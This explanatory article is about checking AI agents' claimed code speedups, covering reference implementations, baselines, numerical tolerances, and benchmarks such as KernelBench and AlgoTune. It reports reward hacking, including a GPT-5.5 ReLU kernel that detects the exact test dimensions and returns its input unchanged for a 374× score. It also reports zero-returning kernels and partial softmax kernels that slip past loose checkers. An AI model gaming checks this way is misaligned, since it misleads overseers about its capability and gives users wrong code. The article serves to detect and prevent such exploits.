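# Checking that an AI agent's claimed speedup is real: trusted references, schedule validation and independent re-solving

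## Claimed speedups and what a correctness check must show

Programmers and researchers often ask AI agents (language models that write code, run it and revise it over many steps) to make existing programs faster. The agent rewrites working code, times the new version and reports the speedup as a ratio. Timing alone cannot confirm the speedup, because an easy way to make a program faster is to skip part of the computation. Evaluators therefore also run a correctness check, which tests whether the faster program still gives the right answers. If the check misses wrong answers, they may accept a speedup that isn't real.

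### A 374× speedup from doing nothing

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on writing GPU kernels, small programs that each run one operation in parallel on a graphics processor. Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so faster kernels make AI cheaper to run. One of the problems was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test input was a grid of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers, each between 0 and 1.

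OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that first checked the dimensions of its input. If they were exactly 4,096 by 393,216, it returned the input unchanged. Otherwise, it ran a real ReLU kernel.

Because no test input was negative, returning the input unchanged gave the right answer, and the program passed the standard check. It ran 374 times faster than the PyTorch ReLU used as the baseline and had the highest score of any kernel in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues then flipped the sign of every input. The right answer was now all zeros, but the program still returned its input, and the largest error was 1.0, about the maximum possible for inputs of that magnitude.

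The limit on memory bandwidth shows that the figure was far from realistic. A correct ReLU has to read 1.6 billion numbers and write 1.6 billion back, which is about 12.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. The processor in the experiment moves at most 4.8 terabytes a second, so the memory traffic alone takes at least about 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's version does little besides this reading and writing, so a correct rewrite could save very little time.

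Zhang and colleagues call the kernel deliberate reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task behind it. They point out that the condition in the code matches the test dimensions exactly, and that the working fallback would protect the program if someone tried other dimensions. Intent is hard to infer from code, but this code seems unlikely to be an accident. GPT-5.5 did not have to guess the dimensions, because the standard prompt includes the function that generates the test inputs.

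However, according to the original description of the benchmark, this function specifies the exact inputs a kernel needs to handle. Read literally, that makes returning the input a correct solution. A useful ReLU must also work on negative numbers, but the check did not include that requirement.

### What a speedup claim asserts

A claim that a program is ten times faster means that it does the same task, gives a correct answer on every input in scope, and takes a tenth of the time under the same conditions. People tend not to state the scope. Zhang and colleagues allow a kernel to specialise in one input size, which is ordinary practice in GPU programming, but not to assume anything about the input's values. Another evaluator could reasonably allow such assumptions, since a kernel that only processes pixel brightness, for example, may never receive a negative number. The evaluator has to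 set the scope before looking at the results, because otherwise any failure can be dismissed as out of scope.

The candidate is the program that the agent submits as an improvement. The checker is the code that decides whether the candidate's output is correct. It often relies on a reference implementation, a trusted program whose outputs are treated as correct. The baseline is the program against which the evaluator times the candidate. One program can be both the reference and the baseline, but a reference has to be right and may be slow, while a baseline should be as fast as what people would otherwise use.

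Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's. If the baseline takes 12 milliseconds and the candidate 3, the speedup is 4×. A speedup of 0.5× means the candidate takes twice as long as the baseline.

To average speedups over n problems, evaluators usually take the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the speedups. A program that is four times faster on one problem and four times slower on another has speedups of 4 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 1, meaning no overall gain, whereas the ordinary average of 2.1 makes the program look about twice as fast. The geometric mean also reduces the effect of extreme results. If one problem in a hundred shows a 374× speedup and the other 99 show no change, the ordinary average is 4.73× but the geometric mean is only 1.06×. The geometric mean offers less protection against a shortcut that works repeatedly. If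 twenty of the hundred problems had false 10× speedups and the rest showed no change, it would rise to 1.58×.

Correct programs do not always agree to the last digit. Computers round intermediate results, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. Checkers for numerical code therefore allow a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as agreement.

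A checker can pass a wrong candidate (a false accept, as with the ReLU kernel) or fail a correct one (a false reject). A wrong candidate has no meaningful speedup, so Zhang and colleagues leave failed kernels out of their averages. A false accept counts as a solved problem and also adds a running time that no correct program could match.

Genuine speedups usually have a cause that someone can inspect. GPT-5.5 also sped up GELU, another function common in neural networks, by 8.5×, and this result held when Zhang and colleagues changed the signs and sizes of the inputs. PyTorch computed that version of GELU as seven separate operations, each reading its input from memory and writing its output back. The new kernel read each number once, did all seven operations and wrote one result, which cut memory traffic roughly sevenfold. It also moved data in larger blocks.

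### Three families of check

Comparing a candidate program's output with that of a trusted program works well when each input has only one right output. Sorting a list of numbers is an example. Given 3, 1, 2, a trusted sorting program returns 1, 2, 3, and a candidate that returns anything else is wrong. The evaluator has to trust the reference program but doesn't need to understand how sorting works, and can use it to generate correct answers for as many inputs as there is time to run.

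A school may have thousands of valid timetables, and two good programs will rarely produce the same one, so comparing a timetable with a reference would reject nearly every correct answer. The evaluator instead checks the timetable against the problem's rules: no teacher is in two rooms at once, no room has two classes at once, and every class gets its full number of hours. A timetable that breaks none of the rules is feasible. If a rule is missing from the check, wrong answers can pass. For example, a checker that doesn't count the hours will accept an empty timetable, which a program can produce very quickly.

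Checking that an answer follows the rules does not show that it is the best possible. Suppose a route planner returns a 12-kilometre route from A to D, through B, as the shortest. The evaluator can confirm that the roads exist, connect and add up to 12 kilometres (4 + 8), but there may still be a shorter route. So the evaluator re-solves the problem, computing the answer again with a separate method, and finds an 11-kilometre route through C (5 + 6). The planner's route is drivable, but it is not the shortest. The check should compare lengths, because different routes can tie for shortest and requiring the same roads could reject a correct answer.

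Many tasks need more than one kind of check. If a scheduling program is said to find the best timetable, the evaluator must check that its timetable follows the rules, then compare it with a second solver's result. Sorting can also be checked by rules, which helps when the list is too long for a slow reference. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Order alone is not enough, because a program could output 1, 1, 1 for any input and still pass. When the claim is about a program rather than a single answer, these tests cover only the inputs the evaluator tried.

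### KernelBench

Much of the evidence on how checks fail comes from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the ReLU case. It has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task consists of a PyTorch program and a function that generates its inputs. The model has to return a faster replacement for the program, in any programming language.

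In the original protocol, the evaluator runs the agent's program and the PyTorch program on five random inputs of the prescribed dimensions and checks that their outputs agree within a set tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) gives the original tolerance as 0.01 and tightens it to 0.0001 for its own experiments; Zhang and colleagues use 0.001. The evaluator then times both programs repeatedly to calculate the speedup, so the PyTorch code is both the correctness reference and the speed baseline.

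Ouyang and colleagues summarise the results with fast_p, the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If a model solves 200 of the 250 tasks correctly and beats PyTorch on 90 of them, its fast_0 is 80% and its fast_1 is 36%. Wrongly accepting an incorrect candidate raises both figures if the candidate runs faster than PyTorch.

With this design, nobody has to write 250 expert kernels as an answer key, and the test runs on new hardware without changes. But each task's random inputs all come from one generator, so drawing more of them does not help if the generator produces too narrow a range. The ReLU test would still have drawn only positive numbers with five hundred inputs instead of five.

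Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab has since revised its benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1* enlarges many of the problems, offers a wider mix of random inputs and lists other tricks, some of which exploit faults in the timing. It also reports that new exploits appear even after known ones are patched. Although the benchmark was meant to verify results automatically, theו paper recommends reading the code of anything that scores high.

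GPT-5.5's overall result shows how much the protocol matters. Under the standard protocol, its code had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43× over PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues then switched on a standard hardware acceleration in the baseline and added hidden inputs, which are test inputs that the agent never sees while it works. With these changes the speedup fell to 0.88×, meaning the code was slower than PyTorch on average. The faster baseline accounts for most of the fall.

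### Speedups as evidence about AI research

Much of AI research consists of making training cheaper and faster, so an agent that can speed up training code can do some of an AI laboratory's work. People therefore also read speedup figures like these as a measure of that ability.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how far AI already automates its own development, uses such a test as evidence. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

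In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document of test results and risk assessments, Anthropic reports a speedup of 69.61× for that model. The score is the average speedup over roughly 30 trials, using the fastest time the model achieved in each trial with all correctness tests passing. Anthropic also found that earlier trials had run on a mixture of processor types. When it repeated them on a fixed type, Mythos Preview's score rose from the published 42.42× to 60.81×. With the essay's 52×, Mythos Preview has three different scores on what appears to be the same test.

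Anthropic does not ask readers to take the multiple at face value. A footnote in the essay explains that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the comparison between models, or with a human, is more informative. This is sensible, but the comparison leans on the checker just as hard. If newer models are also better at finding code that passes without doing the work, false accepts will grow along with skill, and the trend line cannot separate the two. There is some ground for the worry, since Anthropic reports elevated rates of reasoning about the grader in Mythos 5. (That is not evidence of cheating on this particular test.)

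The size of a claimed speedup does not show whether it is real. On a separate kernel-writing task, Anthropic reports a best speedup of 430.93× for Mythos 5, higher than the ReLU shortcut's score, and equates 300× on that task with forty hours of human effort. A real speedup can be this large if the starting program is slow enough, and only checking the output can distinguish it from the speedup of a program that does nothing.

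Outside evaluators use similar evidence. In September, METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR used the result to help assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model on verifiable tasks, based mainly on its strong speedrun performance and on information from Anthropic.

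Anthropic's earlier system cards used automated research tasks to rule out danger, since a model that failed them presumably could not yet accelerate AI research much. For that purpose, a false reject is a worse checker error than a false accept, because it makes a capable model look weak, while a false accept makes automation look nearer than it is. Recent models exceed the top human thresholds on all but one of these tasks. Anthropic now reports the scores only for comparison and bases its risk judgement on other evidence, mainly how the model performs in daily work.

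The figures reach more people than their caveats do. Fortune (2026) covered the June essay alongside news that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development, though the essay argues more cautiously for having the option of one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public and governments further figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know whether the measured progress happened.

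Some of the faster programs also go straight into use. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude achieved an average speedup of roughly 4× across more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biomolecules, and Anthropic is releasing the code. If a check wrongly accepted one of these faster versions, a scientist could base an experiment on an incorrect protein structure.

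## Choosing the trusted implementation and the speed baseline

KernelBench uses the same PyTorch code as the reference for correctness and the baseline for speed. This is convenient but a compromise, because the program that is easiest to trust is rarely the one a competent user would run.

A trusted implementation can be much slower than a suitable speed baseline, as in matrix multiplication. The textbook method is three nested loops, short enough to check by reading. In plain Python, they take a minute or more to multiply two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, while NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, takes a few hundredths of a second. The loops still work very well as the trusted implementation, because the evaluator runs them only once per test input and stores the results. But if they were also the baseline, an agent could replace them with one call to NumPy and report a speedup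 of over 1,000× without saving any time for people who already use NumPy.

### Where the right answers come from

An established library is usually the easiest trusted reference to defend. Thousands of people have run it on inputs the evaluator would never think of, and have reported many of its bugs. But its developers care about speed as well as accuracy, so its output has rounding errors, which can change between versions.

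Often no library does the same job, and the evaluator has only the program that the agent started from. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 32 tasks from scientific applications and supercomputing contests, and requires a candidate to preserve each program's required outputs within set tolerances. The evaluator doesn't need to write a separate answer key, but any bug in the original program is treated as correct, and an agent that fixes it may fail. A candidate can also fail because it rounds differently from the original. When Liu and colleagues recompiled the unchanged programs with stronger optimisation settings, the output of eight of them changed enough to fail the comparison.

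For a single mathematical operation, the evaluator can write a plain loop as the reference and run it in high precision. Adding 0.1 to a running total a million times should give 100,000. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, the loop returns roughly 100,958, almost 1% too high, because each addition rounds and the errors build up. With 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen digits, the error is about 0.000001. A fast candidate that adds the numbers in pairs stays close to 100,000 even in 32 bits, so checking it against the 32-bit loop would wrongly reject the more accurate result. Plain loops are too slow for large inputs, and few people could write one for a climate model.

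Many software projects have maintainers' tests that can also be used to check correctness. GSO, a benchmark of performance problems from real code repositories, counts a task as solved if the candidate passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Tests can cover behaviour that a numerical comparison would miss, such as how a program handles a missing file, but they don't cover behaviour that nobody thought to test.

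*Veritas* (2026) measured that weakness on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks. The audit took the known correct change for each task, removed one block of it and ran the checks again. On 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete version still got full marks. Some of the missing blocks may have been unimportant, but an evaluator of speedups has to catch code that leaves out part of the work. Existing tests are worth running, but on their own they are weak evidence that an implementation is correct.

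### AlgoTune: comparison with a trusted library

AlgoTune (Press et al., 2025) is the standard example of a benchmark built on trusted libraries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 154 coding tasks from domain experts, including gzip compression, AES encryption and convex optimisation. Each task has three Python functions. The first generates a random input from a size and a seed, the second is a reference solver that computes an answer, and the third, `is_solution`, checks whether a candidate's answer is acceptable.

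The reference solvers are mostly short. *SMCEvolve* (2026), which used eight of the tasks, describes them as typically thin wrappers around SciPy, Python's main scientific library, or LAPACK, a collection of linear algebra routines. For example, the reference for one matrix factorisation is SciPy's function for it. References for other tasks use scikit-learn, a machine learning library, or CVXPY, which translates an optimisation problem into a form that a general solver can handle.

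AlgoTune uses library functions as trusted references, but its is_solution function doesn't always require a candidate's output to match the reference's. AES encryption has one right output for a given key and message, so is_solution compares the two outputs. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into three factors, has many right outputs, since flipping the signs of matching columns gives another valid one. For this task, is_solution checks the factors' properties and whether their product reproduces the matrix. For gzip, it decompresses the candidate's file, compares the result with the original text, and requires the file to be no longer than the reference's. Without the length limit, an agent could gain speed by barely compressing the text.

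Within a fixed budget, the agent repeatedly edits the code, times it, checks its correctness and keeps the fastest valid version. That version must then work on held-out inputs. These come from the same generator as the practice inputs, so they catch a program that has memorised answers, but not one that relies on a pattern in the generator's inputs, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that converts benchmarks to a common format, runs 100 inputs per AlgoTune task and times each one ten times.

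The headline score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is the number of tasks n divided by the sum of 1/s over all tasks, where s is the speedup on a task. Since 1/s is the fraction of the original running time that remains, the harmonic mean is how much faster the whole set would run if every task had originally taken equally long. It is stricter than the geometric mean. Speedups of 4 and 0.25 have a geometric mean of 1 but a harmonic mean of 0.47, because the slowdown adds far more time than the speedup saves. The 2025 paper reported an average speedup of 1.58×, which on this measure means finishing in 63% of the original time.

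Stanford AIMS Lab's *AlgoTune* page, which records published results for 18 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, although the page counts any speedup of at least 1.0× as a success. In the experiments in *SEDIMA* (2026), the best model varied by task. Speedups stayed near 1× on many low-level numerical tasks but were much larger on some graph, optimisation and control tasks.

This is probably partly because the references are not equally good baselines. An agent has little to gain when the reference calls a routine that specialists have tuned for decades. *RL4RLA* (2026) ran AlgoTune's agent on its own linear algebra tasks, with SciPy's least-squares function as the reference. On one task, the fastest program the agent found was a call to that same function.

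*SEDIMA* reports large gains on several tasks, including two-dimensional convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over a larger grid of numbers. AlgoTune's reference uses SciPy's direct method, but SciPy also includes a method based on the Fourier transform that is much faster when both grids are large. An agent that switches to the Fourier method produces a real speedup for anyone using the direct method, but a user who had read the documentation would already have that speedup. The direct method is fine for checking that answers are correct, but the Fourier method would be a better baseline for measuring speed.

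### A baseline with the fast mode switched off

KernelBench-Verified measured how much a weak baseline can inflate results. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the standard prompt for each of the 250 KernelBench problems. Each model wrote five independent programs per problem, without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. The programs ran on NVIDIA's H200 processor.

The original KernelBench baseline leaves off TF32, a mode that PyTorch users can switch on with one line of code. TF32 can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster on recent NVIDIA processors, usually with a negligible loss of accuracy for neural networks. It gains this speed by dropping some of the digits. PyTorch normally works with 32-bit numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the range, and 23 for the digits. In TF32 mode, the processor's matrix multiplication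 units, called Tensor Cores, keep the sign, the exponent and ten of the 23 digit bits, which leaves about three decimal digits.

Suppose a task takes 10 milliseconds, 8 of them on matrix multiplication, and enabling TF32 cuts those 8 to 2. A candidate that only enables TF32 finishes in 4 milliseconds, so it scores 2.5× against a baseline without TF32 and 1× against a baseline with it.

GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, and this setting's share of the fall varied by level. At Level 2, which has short sequences of operations, the new baseline alone cut the average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs lowered it slightly more, to 0.85×. TF32 matters less at Level 1, where many of the problems are simple operations without matrix multiplication. There, the hidden inputs cut the speedup from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90×. None of the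 seven models averaged above 1× at any level. The inflation was concentrated in a minority of problems. The new baseline at least halved some model's speedup on 59 of the 250 problems, while speedups on most of the other problems changed much less.

One objection is that this penalises sensible engineering. A good programmer leaves matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library instead of rewriting it by hand, and models that used the library lose most from the change. Zhang and colleagues concede that the choice of baseline affects what their results appear to show, but they regard the penalty as an intended feature of a realistic benchmark, since users already have the library that does the fast part.

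That reply is fair if both programs used the library in the same mode, but they may not have. Zhang and colleagues say they substituted a new baseline time, which suggests that they kept the candidates' original times. One of their examples also suggests a mismatch. On a Level 2 problem with a matrix multiplication and four smaller steps, GPT-5.5 merged the smaller steps and got a speedup of 0.21×, so its program took almost five times as long as PyTorch. They estimate that the smaller steps took only 0.15 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds, so merging them is unlikely to explain such a slowdown. A likelier cause is that the candidate multiplied its matrices with TF32 off while the baseline had it on.

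If so, the 0.88× partly measures whether a model changed a setting. It is still useful to someone who has TF32 on and is deciding whether to adopt these kernels as they are, but it is a weaker measure of how well GPT-5.5 writes kernels.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI work. BF16 uses Tensor Cores without any setting, so neither program gains an advantage from its settings. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× PyTorch's speed at Level 2 and 1.12× at Level 3, but only 0.90× at Level 1. Five of the seven models beat PyTorch at Level 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that matrix multiplication takes about half as long in BF16 as in TF32 while memory is no faster, so cutting memory traffic saves a larger share of the total time. The 1.63× figure covers fewer problems than before, because 84.5% of GPT-5.5's Level 2 programs were correct in BF16, compared with 99.0%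 in the earlier test. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that the model cannot write fast kernels.

TF32 also shows why the trusted implementation and the speed baseline need separate decisions. The baseline should use TF32 because users run it, but the trusted implementation should not, because the lower precision would add error to every comparison. The evaluator can run the same PyTorch program with TF32 off to get the answers and with it on to measure the time.

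Even the corrected baseline favors the models, because it omits torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations automatically and which many users would try before asking an agent to write kernels. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because it fails on some programs, the original benchmark does not use it, and beating the compiler is a different question from beating ordinary PyTorch. They expect including it would make the models look worse at Levels 2 and 3.

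### What settings alone can achieve

An evaluator can measure how weak a baseline is before testing any agent. Liu and colleagues wrote a recipe in advance that changed only build and runtime settings, such as the compiler's optimisation level and thread count. They then scored the result as if an agent had submitted it.

The recipe gained less than 1.25× on 31 of the 32 tasks. The exception was GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. Its build had left off the processor's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, and turning them on made it 2.23× faster. GPT-6 Astra had up to eight hours for each of its three runs on GROMACS and reached between 2.18× and 2.21×, so it gained nothing over the build with vector instructions turned on.

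Using the recipe as the baseline lowered the agents' benchmark scores, which measure the average share of running time saved, by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. On a task that solves large systems of equations, changing the settings gave no speedup, while GPT-6 Astra's programs were 29 to 37 times faster. A missing setting can therefore account for all of one speedup and almost none of another, and an average doesn't show which. Trying the settings first takes little effort and gives the evaluator a separate answer for each task.

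### Faulty references

Sometimes the reference defines a meaningless task. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose correct output is always zero. One takes the largest number in each row and then subtracts the row's average, but by then each row holds only that one number, so the average equals it. Another replaces all positive numbers with zero and then all negative numbers with zero. The third averages the output of a layer that, with PyTorch's default settings, has just shifted its values to average zero.

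GPT-5.5 used this in all three cases by writing programs that return zeros, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. These programs are correct, so no test inputs could have caught them, but they don't show any skill at writing kernels. Zhang and colleagues were right to remove the three problems, because putting them back would raise GPT-5.5's Level 2 average from 0.85× to about 0.98×. They kept three other problems where algebra removes most of the computation, because the output still depends on the input.

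A reference can also give different outputs for the same input. One KernelBench problem runs a type of neural network that carries a memory from step to step. The reference fills that memory with random numbers at the start of each run, so its output varies slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted a version that starts from zeros, which passed because the starting values hardly affect the output after 512 steps. Zhang and colleagues count this as a borderline hack, but part of the fault surely lies with the reference for varying between runs.

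Some references are broken. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports 15 invalid reference solutions among the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and three among 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Even error rates of one or two per cent matter, because an agent that submits correct work fails the affected tasks and the evaluator is likely to blame the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that revive old software, found 28 defects in its own checking code, most of which rejected correct work. The researchers had initially blamed the model for all but one of these defects.

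### Vetting a reference before use

Zhang and colleagues found the constant-zero problems with a simple program. It ran each reference on inputs from three random seeds, repeated this with the inputs rescaled and negated, and flagged any problem whose output never changed. The rescaling was necessary because, with the standard inputs alone, the program also flagged a number of sound problems, mostly deep untrained networks whose outputs differ by less than the rounding error. An even easier check, running each reference twice on the same input, would expose the one with random starting values.

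The evaluator should also pass the reference's own answers through the checker. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, did this with every reference solution, which it computed with the commercial solver Gurobi. Some failures came from the checker, which had overly tight tolerances or wrongly coded constraints. Others came from the reference, which left out constraints or optimised the wrong quantity. Fifteen PhD researchers then spent three weeks comparing the code for all 180 tasks with the original publications. This step matters because if one person misread the problem and wrote both programs, the reference would pass the checker despite being wrong.

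An independent solution can expose such a shared mistake without fifteen experts. *AlgoBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming problems, compares each reference with a brute-force program, which tries every possibility, on inputs small enough for it to finish. *AlgoWorlds* (2026) accepts a recorded best answer only if two different algorithms find it. But when two programs disagree, the evaluator knows only that at least one is wrong. *BenchEvolver* (2026) therefore compares the reference with two other sources, a brute-force solver and separately derived outputs, both based only on the problem statement. If two of the three agree, the third is the natural one to check first. If none agree, the problem statement may be ambiguous.

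The simplest way to test the baseline is to submit it as a candidate, since its speedup over itself should be 1×. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* vets its version of AlgoTune this way. When Liu and colleagues timed their 32 unmodified programs, the measured speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. Measurement error alone was nearly 8% on the worst task, so a single measurement of 1.05× on that task would be weak evidence of a real speedup.

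When agents are judged against a human expert's program, the evaluator can submit that program too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* ran the expert solutions for GSO's 102 tasks, and 13 failed because their speedup over the baseline was not consistent across repeated timings. An agent that matched the expert exactly could also fail those tasks.

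## Deciding when two numerical outputs agree

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded total. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 it can only represent even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again after rounding, and so does adding a second 1. If the two 1s are added together first, the total is 16,777,218. A fast GPU kernel splits a long sum among thousands of threads and combines their partial totals, so it rarely adds in the same order as the reference, and the last digits of a correct result often differ.

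### The usual test

Most checkers accept a number x from the candidate if

|x − x_ref| ≤ atol + rtol · |x_ref|

where x_ref is the matching number from the reference. The output passes only if every number in it does.

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows a larger error for a larger answer, because rounding errors also grow with the answer. If both tolerances are 0.0001, a correct value of 1,000 may be off by about 0.1, and a correct value of 1 by 0.0002. The absolute tolerance, atol, matters near zero. If the right answer is exactly 0, the relative term is also 0, and without atol a candidate that returned 0.000000001 would fail.

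Developers mostly pick these two tolerances by hand and tend to loosen them over time. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, searched the test histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in the Liger-Kernel library allows an absolute difference of 10,000. In vLLM, a library for running language models, a test with both tolerances mostly set to 0.5 missed a memory error that corrupted outputs. It is understandable that developers loosen tolerances, because a false reject interrupts someone's work immediately, while a false accept goes unnoticed.

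A loose tolerance also lets a candidate gain part of its speedup by keeping fewer digits than the baseline, as with TF32. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in correct kernels and ran KernelBench's original check, which sets both tolerances to 0.01. One kind of fault stored results as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and 169 of the 183 kernels with this fault passed. Rounding to the 16-bit format usually changes a number by at most 0.05%, well within the tolerance, but it halves the data the kernel has to write.

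### When a tensor of zeros passes

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. One KernelBench problem applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average correct output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that the largest correct value is about 0.000004 and that KernelBench's current tolerances are 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones.

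A kernel that returns only zeros is never off by more than 0.000004, so it passes at either tolerance setting. Even the stricter setting allows 25 times that error. The relative term doesn't help, because it only adds to the allowed error.

Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 single-operation problems. Four of them accept a tensor (a grid of numbers) filled with zeros at the 16-bit tolerance, and two of those also accept it at the 32-bit tolerance. The researchers excluded all four from their success rates.

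By then, two wrong softmax kernels had already passed the check in their own experiments, which used 16-bit numbers. One scored 1.741×, and they treated it as their best result for two days. It applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its outputs would average about 0.001, so it would have failed under the 32-bit tolerance.

The other kernel scored 283× and wrote only 0.3% of its output. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because an operation limited by memory traffic cannot speed up that much. Each row of its output added up to 0.0026, which is 1,024 divided by 393,216, so it probably computed the first 1,024 numbers of each row and stopped. If so, it would pass at the 32-bit tolerance too. KernelBench's anti-cheating check looks for calls to existing libraries, and neither kernel made any.

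The problem gets worse as the rows get longer, because each correct value gets smaller while the tolerance stays the same. Du and colleagues calculate that the 0.01 tolerance can allow an error of 39% of the correct value with rows of 64 numbers, and 2,500 times the correct value with rows of 393,216.

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the reference output. They divide the square root of the sum of squared errors by the square root of the sum of squared reference values, and require the ratio to be below 0.02. A tensor of zeros gives a ratio of exactly 1, however small the correct values are. They also compare how much of the output the kernel and the reference each fill, and check properties such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of these checks catches both kernels.

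### Deriving a tolerance from rounding error

An evaluator can estimate how much rounding error a correct program should make. The gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit floating-point number, usually written ε, is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Each addition has a relative rounding error of at most ε/2, so ε times the magnitude of the sum is a generous allowance for one addition.

If all the errors in a sum of N terms had the same sign, they could add up to N · ε. For a million terms that is 0.12, or 12% of the output's scale, which is too loose to be much use as a tolerance.

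In practice, positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so N errors of size ε have a total variance of N · ε² and a typical total error of √N · ε. For a million terms, √N is 1,000 and the allowance is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the output's scale, or 0.12 for an output around 1,000.

A correct program will sometimes exceed the typical error, so a checker needs a safety factor. Shi relies on a 2019 theorem by Higham and Mary, which bounds the error at about λ · √N · ε/2 times the sum of the terms' magnitudes, except with a probability of at most about 2N · exp(−λ²/2). With λ = 8, the allowance is 4 · √N · ε. For a million terms, that is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance of rejecting a correct program is below 3 in 100 million for each sum.

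The theorem depends on the errors averaging zero, and sometimes they don't. The 32-bit loop that added 0.1 a million times had an error about 80 times the √N estimate, because many of its rounding errors had the same sign. Shi warns about inputs made of identical values for this reason. On both GPUs that Shi tested, the matrix multiplication units also had a bias towards zero, consistent with cutting off extra digits instead of rounding them. Shi uses a worst-case bound for that step.

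The theorem also uses the sum of the terms' magnitudes rather than the size of the result. This matters because when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result can be tiny even though the rounding errors are not. Du and colleagues made a correct kernel fail KernelBench's check on a sum of 4,096 mixed-sign terms by multiplying the inputs by 300.

Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, use the √N rule in a benchmark of 722 kernels, which they grade on secret inputs. They keep the usual test but replace atol with

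max(atol, ε · √ℓ · max|x_ref|)

where ℓ is the number of terms summed into one output number and max|x_ref| is the largest value in the reference output. When a program multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N one, each output number is a sum of K products, so ℓ = K.

This rule is far too loose for 16-bit sums. In bfloat16, the BF16 format from the previous section, ε is about 0.008, so the rule would allow a million-term sum to differ by nearly eight times the output's scale. Budanaz and colleagues therefore assume that a 16-bit program adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, so that each number passes through only about 20 additions. Their formula, ½ · ε · (log₂ ℓ + 1) with the logarithm rounded up, gives an allowance of about 8% for the same sum.

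They also mark a case ungradeable instead of incorrect if ε · √ℓ reaches rtol, because rounding alone could then explain a failure. For 32-bit numbers, rtol is 0.001, which ε · √ℓ reaches at about 70 million terms.

The rule can only raise atol, never lower it, so it doesn't solve the softmax problem. HPCAgent-Bench's basic atol for 32-bit numbers is 0.00001, and a tensor of zeros would still be within it. However, Budanaz and colleagues also check the output as a whole:

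‖x − x_ref‖₂ ≤ rtol · ‖x_ref‖₂

The double bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. This check was added because errors small enough to pass one by one can still add up across an output. It would also reject an output of all zeros, because the relative error would be 1 and the limit is 0.001.

The L2 check is too weak to use alone. If the correct output is a million equal values and the candidate returns zero for one of them, the relative error is exactly 0.001 and the output passes. The test on individual values catches this error.

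To see how well the two tests work together, Budanaz and colleagues damaged each kernel's correct output in 17 ways. The test on individual numbers accepted up to 7.0% of the damaged outputs from scientific kernels, and adding the L2 test lowered this to at most 3.2%. Correct programs had L2 errors of no more than 3.8% of the allowed limit, so the L2 test seems unlikely to reject many of them.

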